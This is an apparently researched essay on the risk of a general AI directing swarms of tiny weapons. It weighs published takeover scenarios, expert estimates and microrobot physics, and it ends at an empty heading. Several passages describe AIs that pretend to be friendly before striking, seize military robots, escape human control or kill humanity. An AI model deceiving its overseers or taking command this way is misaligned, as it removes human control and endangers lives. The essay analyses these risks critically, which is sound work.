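# General AI in command of swarms of tiny weapons: the combined risk and the evidence for it

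## The scenario and its parts

In this scenario, a general artificial intelligence directs very large numbers of very small autonomous weapons. The weapons might be fliers the size of insects, robots almost too small to see or, in the most extreme version, machines built at the scale of molecules. No such weapon exists, but some of the parts do. Armies fly small drones in coordinated groups, engineers have built swimming robots smaller than a grain of salt, and some people in the AI industry already describe the best models as general intelligence. Whether these parts could be combined and whether people would lose control of the result are separate questions, and the evidence on them is very uneven.

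The idea is nearly thirty years old. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, asked what would happen between armed states that gained molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products by placing atoms or molecules in exact positions. Gubrud used the term "advanced artificial general intelligence" for an AI that could run the factories and the arsenal without people. A post on the question-and-answer site AI Stack Exchange reports that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considers this probably the first use of the term. Gubrud's worst case for an arms race was the arrival of both technologies together. The paper also describes a more modest scenario, in which sabotage devices as small as tiny insects enter a country in peacetime and swarm onto its older weapons at an appointed time. Gubrud based all of this on reasoning about incentives, without experiments.

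### Three layers

The scenario has three levels. The directing AI, at the top, is a general AI system that gives the swarm its goals or orders. The swarm is made up of many machines that coordinate with one another, mostly through local rules, without a person steering each one. The individual machine, at the bottom, has a body, a power supply, sensors and some means of doing harm.

The swarm is the least familiar layer. It is usually compared to flocks of starlings and shoals of fish, as in the Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026). Each animal follows a few simple rules, which together produce the group's movement without central direction. In engineering, the equivalent is decentralised control, in which each machine decides what to do from what it and its neighbours sense, with no central computer. Emergent behaviour is a pattern in the whole swarm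 that nobody programmed into any single member.

Russia's V2U attack drones are a crude example of how one rule can produce both wanted and unwanted behaviour in a group. Their wings have different colours, and the colour can fix a drone's place in a queue of targets. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over that target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue, and the drones behind then follow it. The engineers presumably wanted the drones to take over missed targets but not to jump the queue.

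An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though governments still dispute the legal wording. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two levels of autonomy. With "last mile" autonomy, people have already set the limits of the attack and the machine completes it, in some designs only when jamming has cut the radio link. With full mission autonomy, the system receives a broad goal and works out its own plan of attack. Many weapons already have last-mile autonomy, which is built into the individual machine. Full mission autonomy is closer to what a directing AI would do, but the leading examples are large aircraft such as Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which the developers generally intend as wingmen for human pilots.

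Meaningful human control means that a person understands the weapon and its setting well enough, and soon enough, to make decisions and stop the weapon. A commander with a working stop button lacks this control if they don't know what the swarm is about to do, or find out too late to act. Wood and colleagues suspect that swarms will make understanding, in particular, harder, because a swarm's "reasoning" may be wholly alien to the people overseeing it. They did not test this on operators.

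### What counts as a general AI

A general AI, or AGI, is an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks a person can. That definition is loose, and stricter ones conflict. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across ten areas such as memory and reasoning. Gubrud's test was whether the system could be used wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind, even if it was not conscious. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, equates AGI with superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's.

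Whether AI already counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms educated adults on many tasks. The paper checked this claim against rival definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and found that it held only under definitions based on task performance.

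Public models have improved greatly since then. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects the results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model scored 97.6% on the top tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. In ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the goal of an unfamiliar environment without instructions, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expressed much the same view as his personal opinion. Neither named a test for AGI, and AGI Society notes that no generally accepted one exists.

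Researchers also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that it came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but already general. Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher, replied that a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet first. Earlier in the year, Marcus had objected in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmark scores are a poor measure of real-world flexibility.

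The scenario requires a system that can plan an operation and keep directing many machines when conditions change unexpectedly. Whether that system counts as AGI matters less. A model could have these abilities without meeting some definitions of AGI, and a model that excels at mathematics could still lack them.

### How small is small

Nanoscale means about 1 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), the size of molecules and viruses. Microrobots are smaller than a millimetre but usually far larger than nanoscale, so confusing the two makes the scenario look much closer to being possible than it is.

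Four real devices show the range of sizes. The largest is the Black Hornet 4, a reconnaissance drone somewhat longer than a hand. Its dimensions come from the trade site Army Technology, and its flight figures come from its maker's page, Teledyne FLIR's *Black Hornet® 4 PRS*. The second is an insect-sized flier from China's National University of Defense Technology, which Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) got to hover on its own battery in *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system*. The third is a microrobot described in Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World's Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025). The smallest are shapes of folded DNA. *Advances in programmable DNA nanostructures enabling stimuli-responsive drug delivery and multimodal biosensing* recounts how a Caltech researcher first made them in 2006 by pinning one long strand into place with hundreds of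 short ones.

| Device | Size | Length relative to a 100 nm machine | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hornet 4 | 255 mm long, about 70 g | about 2.5 million times | Flies for more than 30 minutes and carries cameras |
| Flapping-wing flier | 68 mm wingspan, just under 1 g | 680,000 times | Flies for more than 4 minutes on its own battery |
| Microrobot | 0.2 by 0.3 by 0.05 mm | 2,000 to 3,000 times | Swims in liquid and responds to its surroundings |
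| Folded-DNA shape | about 100 nm across | the same | Holds a designed shape |

Smaller fliers than the one in the table exist. *Untethered subcentimeter flying robots* (Sui, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes one that weighs 21 mg and measures 9.4 mm. It carries no power source, and according to heise online's *World's smallest untethered flying robot is just under one centimeter tall*, it can fly only inside a strong, varying external magnetic field. This seriously limits its use as a weapon, because somebody would have to bring the field to the target.

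At the smallest sizes, it becomes less clear what counts as a robot. *Advancements in DNA‐Driven Precision Modulation of Cell Surface Receptor* describes DNA "nanorobots" that creep along the membrane of a living cell. Each one travels about 95 nanometres, and in simulations some 19,000 of them acting together moved the cell by 87 micrometres. This is a kind of collective action, but it depends on the chemistry of the cell membrane and on signals inside the cell. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* notes that the line between a robot and a targeted drug blurs at the nanoscale, and that power, movement, sensing and computing all get harder as devices shrink. Few working machines have left the laboratory, and *Technology Roadmap of Micro/Nanorobots* describes deployment as still limited.

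Popular accounts call almost anything small "nano", which blurs large differences in size. When DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced its Nano Air Vehicle programme in 2005, it allowed aircraft of up to 7.5 cm and 10 grams, according to AeroVironment's *2021 Use Case Nano Hummingbird* (2021). A 7.5 cm aircraft is 750,000 times as long as a 100 nm machine. Teledyne FLIR also markets the 70-gram Black Hornet as a nano drone.

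In June 2025, Army Recognition's *China Reveals Bionic Microdrone with AI and Radar-Evading Tech for Covert Surveillance* (2025) called a mosquito-like machine from the National University of Defense Technology a "nanodrone". It was 2 cm long and weighed at most 0.3 grams, according to TVB News' *China's National University of Defence Technology develops robotic mosquito* (2025). Sixteen months later, Lu and colleagues at the same university wrote that no flapping-wing flier under a gram had previously managed sustained, stable flight without a tether, so the mosquito was probably much further from military use than the coverage implied.

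Scientists also use the word "nanorobot" loosely. *Use of Micro/Nanorobots In Vivo for the Eradication of Bacterial Biofilm* applies "micro/nanorobots" to anything from about 300 nanometres to 300 micrometres, a range that begins above the nanoscale.

Smaller weapons are not necessarily more dangerous. Even Gubrud, who took molecular machines seriously, expected useful devices to have a minimum size and thought larger systems might be able to defend themselves against tiny ones.

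### Five conditions and two routes

The full scenario happens only if all of the following hold:

1. The machines work outside a laboratory and can do harm.
2. Factories can turn them out in huge numbers, or the machines can self-replicate, meaning that they make copies of themselves from materials around them.
3. They can coordinate in those numbers.
4. A general AI directs them.
5. Human control fails, so that nobody can correct the machines or recall them, that is, stop or withdraw them after release.

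If one of the scenario's conditions is not met, a lesser danger may well remain. Drones of ordinary size under human command already do great damage without general AI. Coordination is still far short of what the scenario requires. In March 2026, the Straits Times reported that some Ukrainian analysts expected mature swarms of even tens of drones to be another two or three years away.

All five conditions must hold for the scenario to happen, but they are not independent, so multiplying five separate guesses will probably give too low a probability. Gubrud expected human-level AI to speed up the design of molecular machines enormously. If so, the system that might direct the swarm would also help to make the machines work and to mass-produce them. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition has an even chance. The chance of all five is about 3% if they are independent, but it could be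 as high as 50% if the same development tends to bring them about together.

A general AI could come to direct a swarm by either of two routes. In the first, people hand over command. Wood and colleagues write that as AI speeds up combat, commanders may begin to see human involvement as a bottleneck and reduce it. A machine could then end up in charge without anyone deciding outright to put it there. Gubrud described a possible result, a war machine that runs itself and goes into action without delay or resistance.

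In the other route, an AI system takes command without being given it. Gubrud cited the argument that machines will inevitably escape human control, and the worry has become more immediate since. Mondaq's *Special Edition* reports that in autumn 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that swarms of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet within a year, perhaps in as little as six months. Those swarms would be software, so to command the scenario's weapons, an AI system would also have to seize existing machines or get new ones built. Amodei's warning about the internet is not evidence that it could do either.

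The routes differ in how they affect human control. After a handover, officers may keep a working recall order for years, and it would take a separate failure for them to lose it. When an AI system takes command, humans lose control immediately. Outsiders can partly trace a handover through contracts, doctrine and orders, but signs of a takeover would have to come from how AI systems behave in tests and in use.

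The only evidence for the scenario as a whole consists of published scenarios and expert estimates, which are judgements, not measurements. Whether tiny machines can work and do harm is largely a question of physics, and laboratory devices provide a check on the answer. Evidence on whether they can be made in large numbers comes from manufacturing and, for molecular machines, from the theory of self-replication. Coordination has the strongest evidence, since mathematicians can prove results about swarms and engineers can run them with human operators in the loop. Experiments that put a general AI model in charge of a group of machines provide evidence on the fourth condition, and the swarm weapons that armies use and order indicate how far control has been handed over. Evidence on the failure of human control comes from studies of how oversight breaks down and from the rules that states have,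 or have not, agreed to prevent it.

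## Published scenarios and expert estimates

Few published works include both a general AI and very small weapons. Those that do usually spend chapters on the AI and a sentence or two on the weapons, so readers learn much more about why an AI might attack than about whether its weapons would work.

### Takeover stories

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, published the best-known version of this scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI pretends to be friendly while it prepares, then strikes. In one form of the strike, the AI has already spread self-replicating nanotechnology around the world. The nanotechnology grows into tiny factories that make, among other things, mosquito-like robots that seek out targets. Bostrom mentioned the robots in half a sentence, as an example, and thought that a sufficiently capable AI would probably find something more effective.

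The book makes no engineering case for the robots, and its assumptions make one unnecessary. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, explains that Bostrom imagined an AI with "superpowers" such as hacking, strategy and technology research. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that good at research could presumably build any weapon that physics allows. If the robots are physically possible, the definition therefore implies that the AI could meet the scenario's first two conditions, working machines and huge numbers of them. The robots would need little coordination, because the attack starts everywhere at a set time.

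The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similar gain in power. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be to people roughly what people are to mice. Davis asked whether the better comparison might be an elephant and a mouse.

Bostrom argued in much more detail for the last two conditions, that an AI would be in command and that people would be unable to stop it. His central idea is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one project to take control of the world. In an example with invented durations, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to a crossover point, after which its own work drives most of its improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then finish three months before its nearest rival reached the crossover. Such a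 lead is decisive only if progress speeds up sharply near the end.

A project with such an advantage might still not use it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 but did not use it to impose a world government. Bostrom gave several reasons why an AI might show less restraint. A state will not normally risk all its territory for a ten per cent chance of a tenfold expansion, but an AI that valued every extra unit of resources equally might take more such gambles. Human conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of them can then shut out the other twenty-five. A single AI would not have this problem. An AI could therefore lack these human restraints, but whether real systems do depends on how developers train them, and Bostrom wrote before any of today's models existed.

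*Nanoweapons* (2017), by the physicist Louis Del Monte, begins with the weapons. It extrapolates from military research on nanoscale materials to autonomous "smart nanobots" controlled by extremely capable computers later this century. This supports the first condition only weakly. Del Monte counts any military technology that uses nanotechnology as a nanoweapon, which makes the path from present products to nanobots look smoother than it is. A nanobot would need a power supply, sensors and a computer, which a stronger material does not, so progress in materials is little evidence of when anyone could build a robot that small.

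*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a detailed forecast with two endings. In the darker one, the United States and China hand more and more decisions to their AI systems because each fears falling behind. The AI systems fill special economic zones with robot factories and design new weapons, including insect-sized drones that attack infantry unnoticed and bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones. The AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and uses drones against the survivors. The insect-sized and bird-sized drones appear in only one sentence and do not bring about the ending.

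Kokotajlo and colleagues argue at length that AI would be given command and that human control would fail. In their scenario, competition gives both governments a reason to delegate, and training produces systems whose aims differ from what the developers intended. They also give reasons for expecting mass production, including how quickly factories switched to making weapons in the Second World War. They assume that insect-sized weapons would work and coordinate, but the story would end the same way without these weapons.

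Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell another such story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their fictional AI, Sable, depends on people for a long time before it does without them. They spend most of the book arguing for the fifth condition, that nobody would be able to correct such a system. To support the first condition, they point to living cells as proof that molecular machinery can work.

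Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer Sable's route as a forecast. They compare the situation to a chess game against a far stronger program, where a person can predict defeat without predicting the moves. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who expect a superintelligence to escape human control also generally consider a bad outcome likely but the exact course of events unpredictable.

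This limits what we can learn about swarms from the takeover stories. Proof that mosquito-like robots are impossible would barely change their authors' views, because they would expect the AI to use something else. Their confidence that an AI would win is also no reason to think it would win with swarms. Somebody could accept their whole argument and still consider tiny weapons one of the least likely means.

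### Swarms without a general AI

*Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, shows small drones that recognise and kill particular people. Unknown attackers use them against students at a university. People choose the victims, and there is no general AI in the film. In the film, cheap, coordinated drones already work, and the failure is in controlling who can get them.

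The defence analyst Paul Scharre replied that the film's future requires several unlikely things to happen together: governments mass-produce such drones, defences fail, and terrorists obtain the weapons in large numbers. The physicist Max Tegmark and others answered that states may well have an incentive to build large drone armies and that defending against small drones is hard. Some people in AI safety complained instead that drones distract from the real danger of self-improving AI.

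Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, took the common objections and asked what would have to be true for each to fail. The result is four conditions under which swarms could become a global catastrophic risk:

1. General AI comes late compared with narrow AI and manufacturing.
2. Drones become extremely cheap, with prices below a dollar each.
3. Defences lag behind attack.
4. The world's military posture encourages swarms as a strategic offensive weapon that can kill civilians.

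The first condition answers the objection that superintelligence will arrive before anyone can build large swarms. Swarms would be the main danger only if superintelligence came at least several years after engineers had fitted something like a self-driving car's abilities into a small drone. Turchin noted that small camera drones cost about $30 in 2018 and estimated that mass production could lower the price to around $1.30. That is close to the price threshold, but the estimate assumes that a general formula for economies of scale applies to drones.

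For the third condition, Turchin argued that defences usually cost more than the weapons they stop and appear only after them, as missile defence did. Ukraine has since developed cheap interceptor drones, which are a partial counterexample. The fourth condition rests on a comparison with the nuclear arms race, in which each side built far more warheads than it needed because it expected to lose most of them to a first strike or to defences. Drone stockpiles could grow in the same way, and a mistaken command or a hacker could then set them off.

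Turchin concluded that swarms alone could in principle wipe out humanity but probably won't. That would require a delay in general AI, very large stockpiles and an accidental order to attack everyone. Turchin put the chance at 1 per cent, but gave no calculation or time frame. A more likely danger is that swarms would add to the destruction in a world war also fought with nuclear and biological weapons, and so contribute to the collapse of civilisation.

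The first condition for the 1 per cent estimate is that general AI arrives late, so the estimate does not cover a general AI in command of a swarm. Turchin treated that case separately. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had supposed that a superintelligence would create its own military infrastructure after working out how proteins fold. Turchin called this only an assumption and suggested that a "young" AI might not have time to do so and would take over existing military robots instead. The AI would also not need to be superintelligent if a large robot army already existed.

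General models have improved greatly since 2018, but the tens of billions of small military drones that Turchin thought possible in the 2020s have not appeared. The condition that general AI arrives late therefore looks doubtful. By Turchin's reasoning, this makes a catastrophe from swarms alone less likely and shifts the concern to what an AI could do with the robots that armies already own.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, consider autonomous weapons a nearer danger than superintelligent AGI because the danger depends on fewer assumptions about future technology. They argue that when machines replace soldiers, a country that starts a war loses fewer of its own people, so its government faces less political opposition. Strong states may then attack weak ones more readily, and rivals may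 enter small conflicts that escalate. These risks don't depend on the weapons being tiny or commanded by a general AI, and they remain even if people keep control of the weapons.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume that the weapons obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. They call this assumption optimistic. It strengthens their case, because better engineering would not remove the danger and more capable weapons would make war even easier to choose. The harm they describe is more frequent war, not extinction, so a reader can agree that this danger is closer and still think a hostile superintelligence would be worse.

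*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) goes further, arguing that superintelligence adds little to near-term risk because for every threat it poses, there is a similar or earlier one from people working with a narrower but very capable AI. If so, general AI is the least necessary part of the swarm scenario. The argument is convincing for ordinary killer robots, but the paper assumes without argument that people could make self-replicating nanotechnology without a superintelligence. Gubrud, by contrast, expected that work to depend heavily on advanced AI.

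*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) defines a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions within several years. It concludes that autonomous weapons by themselves are unlikely to cause one in the near future. Swarms appear somewhat less cost-effective than existing weapons of mass destruction, and states that want those existing weapons often already have them or can build them.

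Supply is another barrier. Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast obsolete. Ukraine's government reported that the country made more than two million drones in 2024. Most were small and flown by human pilots, not coordinated as a swarm, but they show how fast a country at war can expand production. Maas and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that motivated states might raise output well beyond what was then possible.

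Maas and colleagues' point about size has held up better. They doubt that very small drones could do much more than reconnaissance, because their power, range, computing and payload are limited. Billions of insect-sized machines might be affordable but harmless, while machines large enough to do serious harm cost more and are harder to deliver. The full scenario requires a way around this trade-off. Their chapter leaves AGI aside, so they do not consider whether a general AI could find one. They regard the combination of military AI and nuclear weapons as the greater catastrophic risk.

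### The infrastructure objection

An AI that got rid of people would lose the workers who run the power stations, mines and chip factories it depends on. Critics of takeover stories object that it would first need enough robots to replace those workers, and that intelligence alone would not produce the robots quickly. New machines need materials, specialised factories and repeated testing, and some knowledge comes only from practice. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and a first factory for molecular machines, built in secret by people hired over the internet, would hardly be easier to develop.

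Defenders of the stories have several replies. Some say an AI could work through human companies, paying for parts and labour as any customer does. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* argued that suppliers who each see only one component would have little reason to ask about the whole. Others expect development to be much shorter when the research is done by many copies of an AI that thinks faster than people. Turchin suggests that an AI could seize robots that others have built. In *AI 2027*, the AI waits, because governments and companies are glad to build robot factories for it.

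Faster thinking is the weakest reply when physical work causes the delay. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins with high accuracy, which was a large part of the problem that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had expected a superintelligence to solve on its way to molecular machines. This gave biologists an excellent tool but did not lead to a molecular factory. A much better reply is that the AI could wait for people to build the infrastructure themselves, and would then need neither secrecy nor a sudden breakthrough.

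Waiting, though, turns the sudden strike from hidden factories into a handover that takes years, during which people can see the robots multiply and can still decide to stop. The objection is therefore strong against a surprise attack with newly invented nanomachines but weak against an AI that eventually commands a large robot force.

### Estimates

The figure that writers quote most often for nanotechnology weapons comes from Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). They informally polled participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. The questionnaire asked for the probability that various causes would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion or end humanity before 2100. These are some of the median answers:

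| Cause | At least 1 million deaths | At least 1 billion deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons based on molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Nanotechnology weapons thus tied with superintelligent AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Del Monte's book presents the 5 per cent as a warning from experts, which gives it more authority than Sandberg and Bostrom did. They advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt. They left out blank answers, although some respondents may have meant them as zero. They also warned that asking about vivid, separate dangers can inflate the estimates.

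The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, and few of them are likely to have been specialists in molecular manufacturing. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) pointed to a similar bias in published estimates of existential risk, because people who think the danger is large are more likely to write about it.

Readers cannot derive the probability of an AI-directed swarm from this table. Multiplying the two 5 per cent figures would wrongly treat the risks as independent, and adding them would count some scenarios twice, because a respondent who imagined an AI with nanoweapons could have included that scenario in either row or both.

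Later estimates give nanotechnology much less prominence. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at about one in ten. It gives nanotechnology no separate figure, but includes it among "other" human-made risks, which together get one in fifty. Forecasters on Metaculus, asked what would be the cause if a catastrophe killed at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, have given nanotechnology a far smaller share than AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war. The drop since 2008 probably owes more to a change in what worries people than to any new measurement, since molecular manufacturing lost attention as AI and biotechnology advanced.

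Estimates of the risk from AI itself vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists in AI risk gave a median probability of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with strong records on short-term questions gave 0.38 per cent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged. A good record on questions that resolve within a year or two may be weak evidence of accuracy about events decades away.

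*The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, Pacific Standard's review of Bostrom's book, draws the harsher conclusion that nobody has a basis for assigning probabilities to such outcomes, because there are no precedents or stable assumptions. That goes a little too far, because people have to decide how much to spend on unprecedented risks, and a stated number at least lets others see and dispute the judgement behind it. But nobody can correct these numbers against past cases, as they can for earthquakes or aircraft failures.

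Scenarios can lay out a possible path and show which steps need checking, such as building the robot factories that an AI would need before it could do without people. But each detail that makes a scenario easier to picture also makes it less probable, because one more thing has to come true. For example, an AI cannot be more likely to defeat humanity with mosquito-like robots than to defeat humanity at all.

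## What small size does to a machine

Shrinking a machine reduces its volume much faster than its surface. A copy one-tenth as long has a hundredth of the surface and a thousandth of the volume. Weight, momentum and the energy in a battery depend on volume. The light a solar cell collects depends on surface, and drag at very small sizes depends on length. A tiny machine therefore has very little momentum or stored energy compared with the forces that slow it down, and engineers cannot make a microrobot by scaling down a drone.

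*Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a swimming robot from Penn and Michigan, made from a sliver of silicon measuring 210 by 340 by 50 micrometres. It carries solar cells, temperature sensors, a processor and memory, and has a ten-thousandth of the volume of the smallest earlier digitally programmable robot. According to Penn Engineering, the US Army and Air Force helped to fund the work, though the researchers propose uses in medicine and manufacturing.

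### Swimming without momentum

How a body moves through a fluid depends on its Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial forces to viscous forces. The number equals the body's speed times its length, divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity, which for water is about 1 square millimetre per second. A person swimming at 1 metre per second has a Reynolds number of nearly 2 million and glides between strokes. The Penn and Michigan robot is 0.34 millimetres long and swims at 3 to 5 micrometres per second, so its Reynolds number is roughly 0.001. If its power failed, it would coast for perhaps a few tens of nanometres.

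Without inertia, many ordinary ways of swimming fail. A paddle that swings forward and then back along the same path pushes the water forward and then back by the same amount, however fast each stroke is. Marc Miskin, who led the work at Penn, compared pushing on water at this size to pushing through tar. His team's robot has no moving parts. It passes a current through the liquid between its electrodes, the electric field moves ions, and the ions drag water past the robot's body. The robot can go straight, turn or follow an arc by changing which of its four electrodes are positive.

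At that speed, a metre takes two to four days. Penn Engineering's announcement gives a much higher top speed, one body length per second, and mentions groups that travel like a school of fish. Both claims come from a companion study, *Electrokinetic Propulsion for Electronically Integrated Microscopic Robots* (Hanson, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2024), which describes simpler robots with solar cells and electrodes but no computer. A camera tracked these robots, and a computer outside the dish steered them by aiming patterns of light at their motors. Three of them swam different paths in unison, and others formed a chain behind a leader. At one body length (about 0.3 mm) per second, the Reynolds number rises to about 0.1 and a metre takes just under an hour. The robot that can choose its own movements is 60 to 100 times slower than these externally steered ones.

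Lassiter and colleagues expect better circuits to increase the speed up to tenfold, which would cut the time to travel a metre to six to nine hours. They also mention speeds of a few body lengths per second, but that would require a more than hundredfold increase.

Neither kind of robot can move itself in air, because both need liquid to push on. A gentle breeze of 1 metre per second travels about 3,000 of the robot's body lengths every second, roughly 250,000 times as fast as the robot swims. The robots would also have difficulty in natural water. Hanson and colleagues found that, for a given electric current, a robot's speed is inversely proportional to the liquid's conductivity. Seawater conducts roughly 5,000 times as well as the salt solution in their tests, so the same current would move a robot there at about one five-thousandth of the speed. The robots also sink and travel along the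 bottom of the dish.

### A million robots on 75 milliwatts

A million of the robots built by Lassiter and colleagues would probably be affordable, but they would have too little energy to break or burn much, however well they cooperated. The team puts the cost of its first robots at under a dollar each and expects about a cent each in mass production, so a million might cost $10,000. Each robot's solar cells supply only about 75 nanowatts, so the million would share 75 milliwatts. An ordinary 5-watt phone charger delivers more than 60 times as much. Over 24 hours of bright light, the million robots together would collect about 6.5 kilojoules, or one and a half food calories.

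Even this small supply requires strong light. Lassiter and colleagues found that the robot needs at least 200 watts of light per square metre to compute and swim. Sunlight easily provides that, but ordinary room lighting is far too weak. The cells already take up most of the robot, according to Michigan Engineering's *World’s smallest programmable robots perform tasks*, so there is little room for more. A battery would not help much, because its capacity shrinks with volume. ASME's *The Push for Truly Autonomous Microrobots* concludes that continuously supplying energy from outside is more practical.

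Scarce power also limits computing. The smallest modern transistors leak current even when idle, so the Michigan team used an older manufacturing process whose transistors are larger but leak less. That left room for about 500 bits of memory, enough for about 60 characters of text. A program can have at most 32 instructions, so the team designed single instructions for whole actions, such as measuring the temperature or moving for a set number of cycles.

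This is enough for simple decisions. In one experiment, the robot compared each temperature reading with the previous one. If the water was cooler, the robot moved in an arc, and if it was warmer, the robot turned on the spot. When the researchers cooled part of the bath, this rule took the robot to a warmer area without anyone steering it.

Timing is less reliable in small machines. The robot's default routine takes about 60 seconds at 10 °C but only 20 seconds at 40 °C, because its onboard clock speeds up with heat. In Bostrom's story, hidden machines all strike at a set time. Clocks like these would drift apart within minutes unless the machines shared an outside signal.

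Lassiter and colleagues estimate that a newer manufacturing process could increase the memory nearly a hundredfold. That would be about 50,000 bits, but today's general AI models need many millions of times more. The directing AI would therefore have to run elsewhere, and the machines would need a way to receive its orders.

### Orders and recall

The researchers program the robots with flashes of light. When a robot detects a sequence of flashes that acts as a passcode, it stores the next flashes as instructions. Lassiter and colleagues use one passcode for all the robots and another for each type, so an operator can address the whole group or part of it. Penn Engineering also describes a unique address for each robot. To report a temperature, a robot wiggles in a coded pattern, which a researcher decodes with a camera and a microscope. The robots have no direct link with one another, though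 an outside controller could relay messages between them.

Knutsson notes in *Tiny autonomous robots can now swim on their own* that the robots cannot carry antennas, so radio is not an alternative. An antenna works well when its length is a sizeable part of the wavelength, often a quarter. For Bluetooth and most Wi-Fi, a quarter of the wavelength is about 3 centimetres, roughly 90 times the length of the robot. A much shorter antenna wastes most of its power as heat. To use an antenna no longer than itself, the robot would need a frequency of around 220 gigahertz, and water absorbs such waves within a fraction of a millimetre.

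Transmitting also takes far more power than the robot has. A Bluetooth chip typically draws several milliwatts while sending, tens of thousands of times the robot's supply. The robot would need to save all its power for about a minute to send for a thousandth of a second, and it can't store that much energy.

Receiving is easier, because the sender can be as powerful as its owner likes. An operator could therefore order every robot within reach of a bright lamp to stop, but would need a microscope to see which ones had obeyed. Robots in muddy water would miss the order. They would also lose power, and when the light returned they would restart in their default routine, a repeated back-and-forth motion. Cutting the light would stop these robots more reliably than sending an order, but an operator cannot cut off sunlight outdoors.

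Calling the robots back is impractical at this speed. A robot 10 metres away would need three to six weeks to swim back, even in still water.

A larger machine nearby could carry a proper radio and pass orders to the robots by light. That would solve part of the problem, but the swarm would depend on relays that are much easier to find and destroy than the robots.

### Working together

Lassiter and colleagues usually tested their robots one at a time. When they showed that different robots could follow different instructions, they used two.

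Cornell's work has gone further towards cooperation. In September 2026, a group led by the physicist Itai Cohen reported an array of 54 artificial cilia, tiny paddles modelled on the hairs some single-celled organisms use to swim. Each paddle has two hinges that move one after the other, so it returns by a different path and pushes liquid in one direction, which a single hinge could not do at this scale. Two temperature-sensing circuits control the paddles and exchange electrical pulses. Centrum.cz's *Mají velikost tloušťky vlasu* explains that the faster-oscillating circuit leads and the other settles into a fixed rhythm behind it.

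The array runs without anyone steering it. In its simplest mode, the flow reverses when the temperature passes a threshold. The circuits can also adjust the pumping speed gradually, or set the direction of flow according to which side is warmer. The moving liquid carries heat, which changes the temperatures the circuits measure next. Even with rules this simple, a machine that changes the conditions it responds to is harder to predict than one that only reacts to them.

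The Chinese news site ScienceNet described the array as 54 robots in formation. That overstates the achievement, because only two circuits make decisions and the paddles cannot travel. The Greek site Gazzetta notes that the paddles are fixed in a six-by-nine grid in a laboratory.

Large groups of free-moving, programmable microrobots remain a research goal. *Cornell leads $15 million effort to build teams of microscopic robots* (2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation is funding four universities to develop processors, sensors and programming tools for such robots. Cornell has already built robots 40 to 70 micrometres long that respond to electronic signals. The project aims to make robots like these fully programmable and to study how large groups of them can share information and coordinate their movements. The researchers plan to use them first to detect fungal infections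 in crops and tumour cells in tissue.

### Down to the nanoscale

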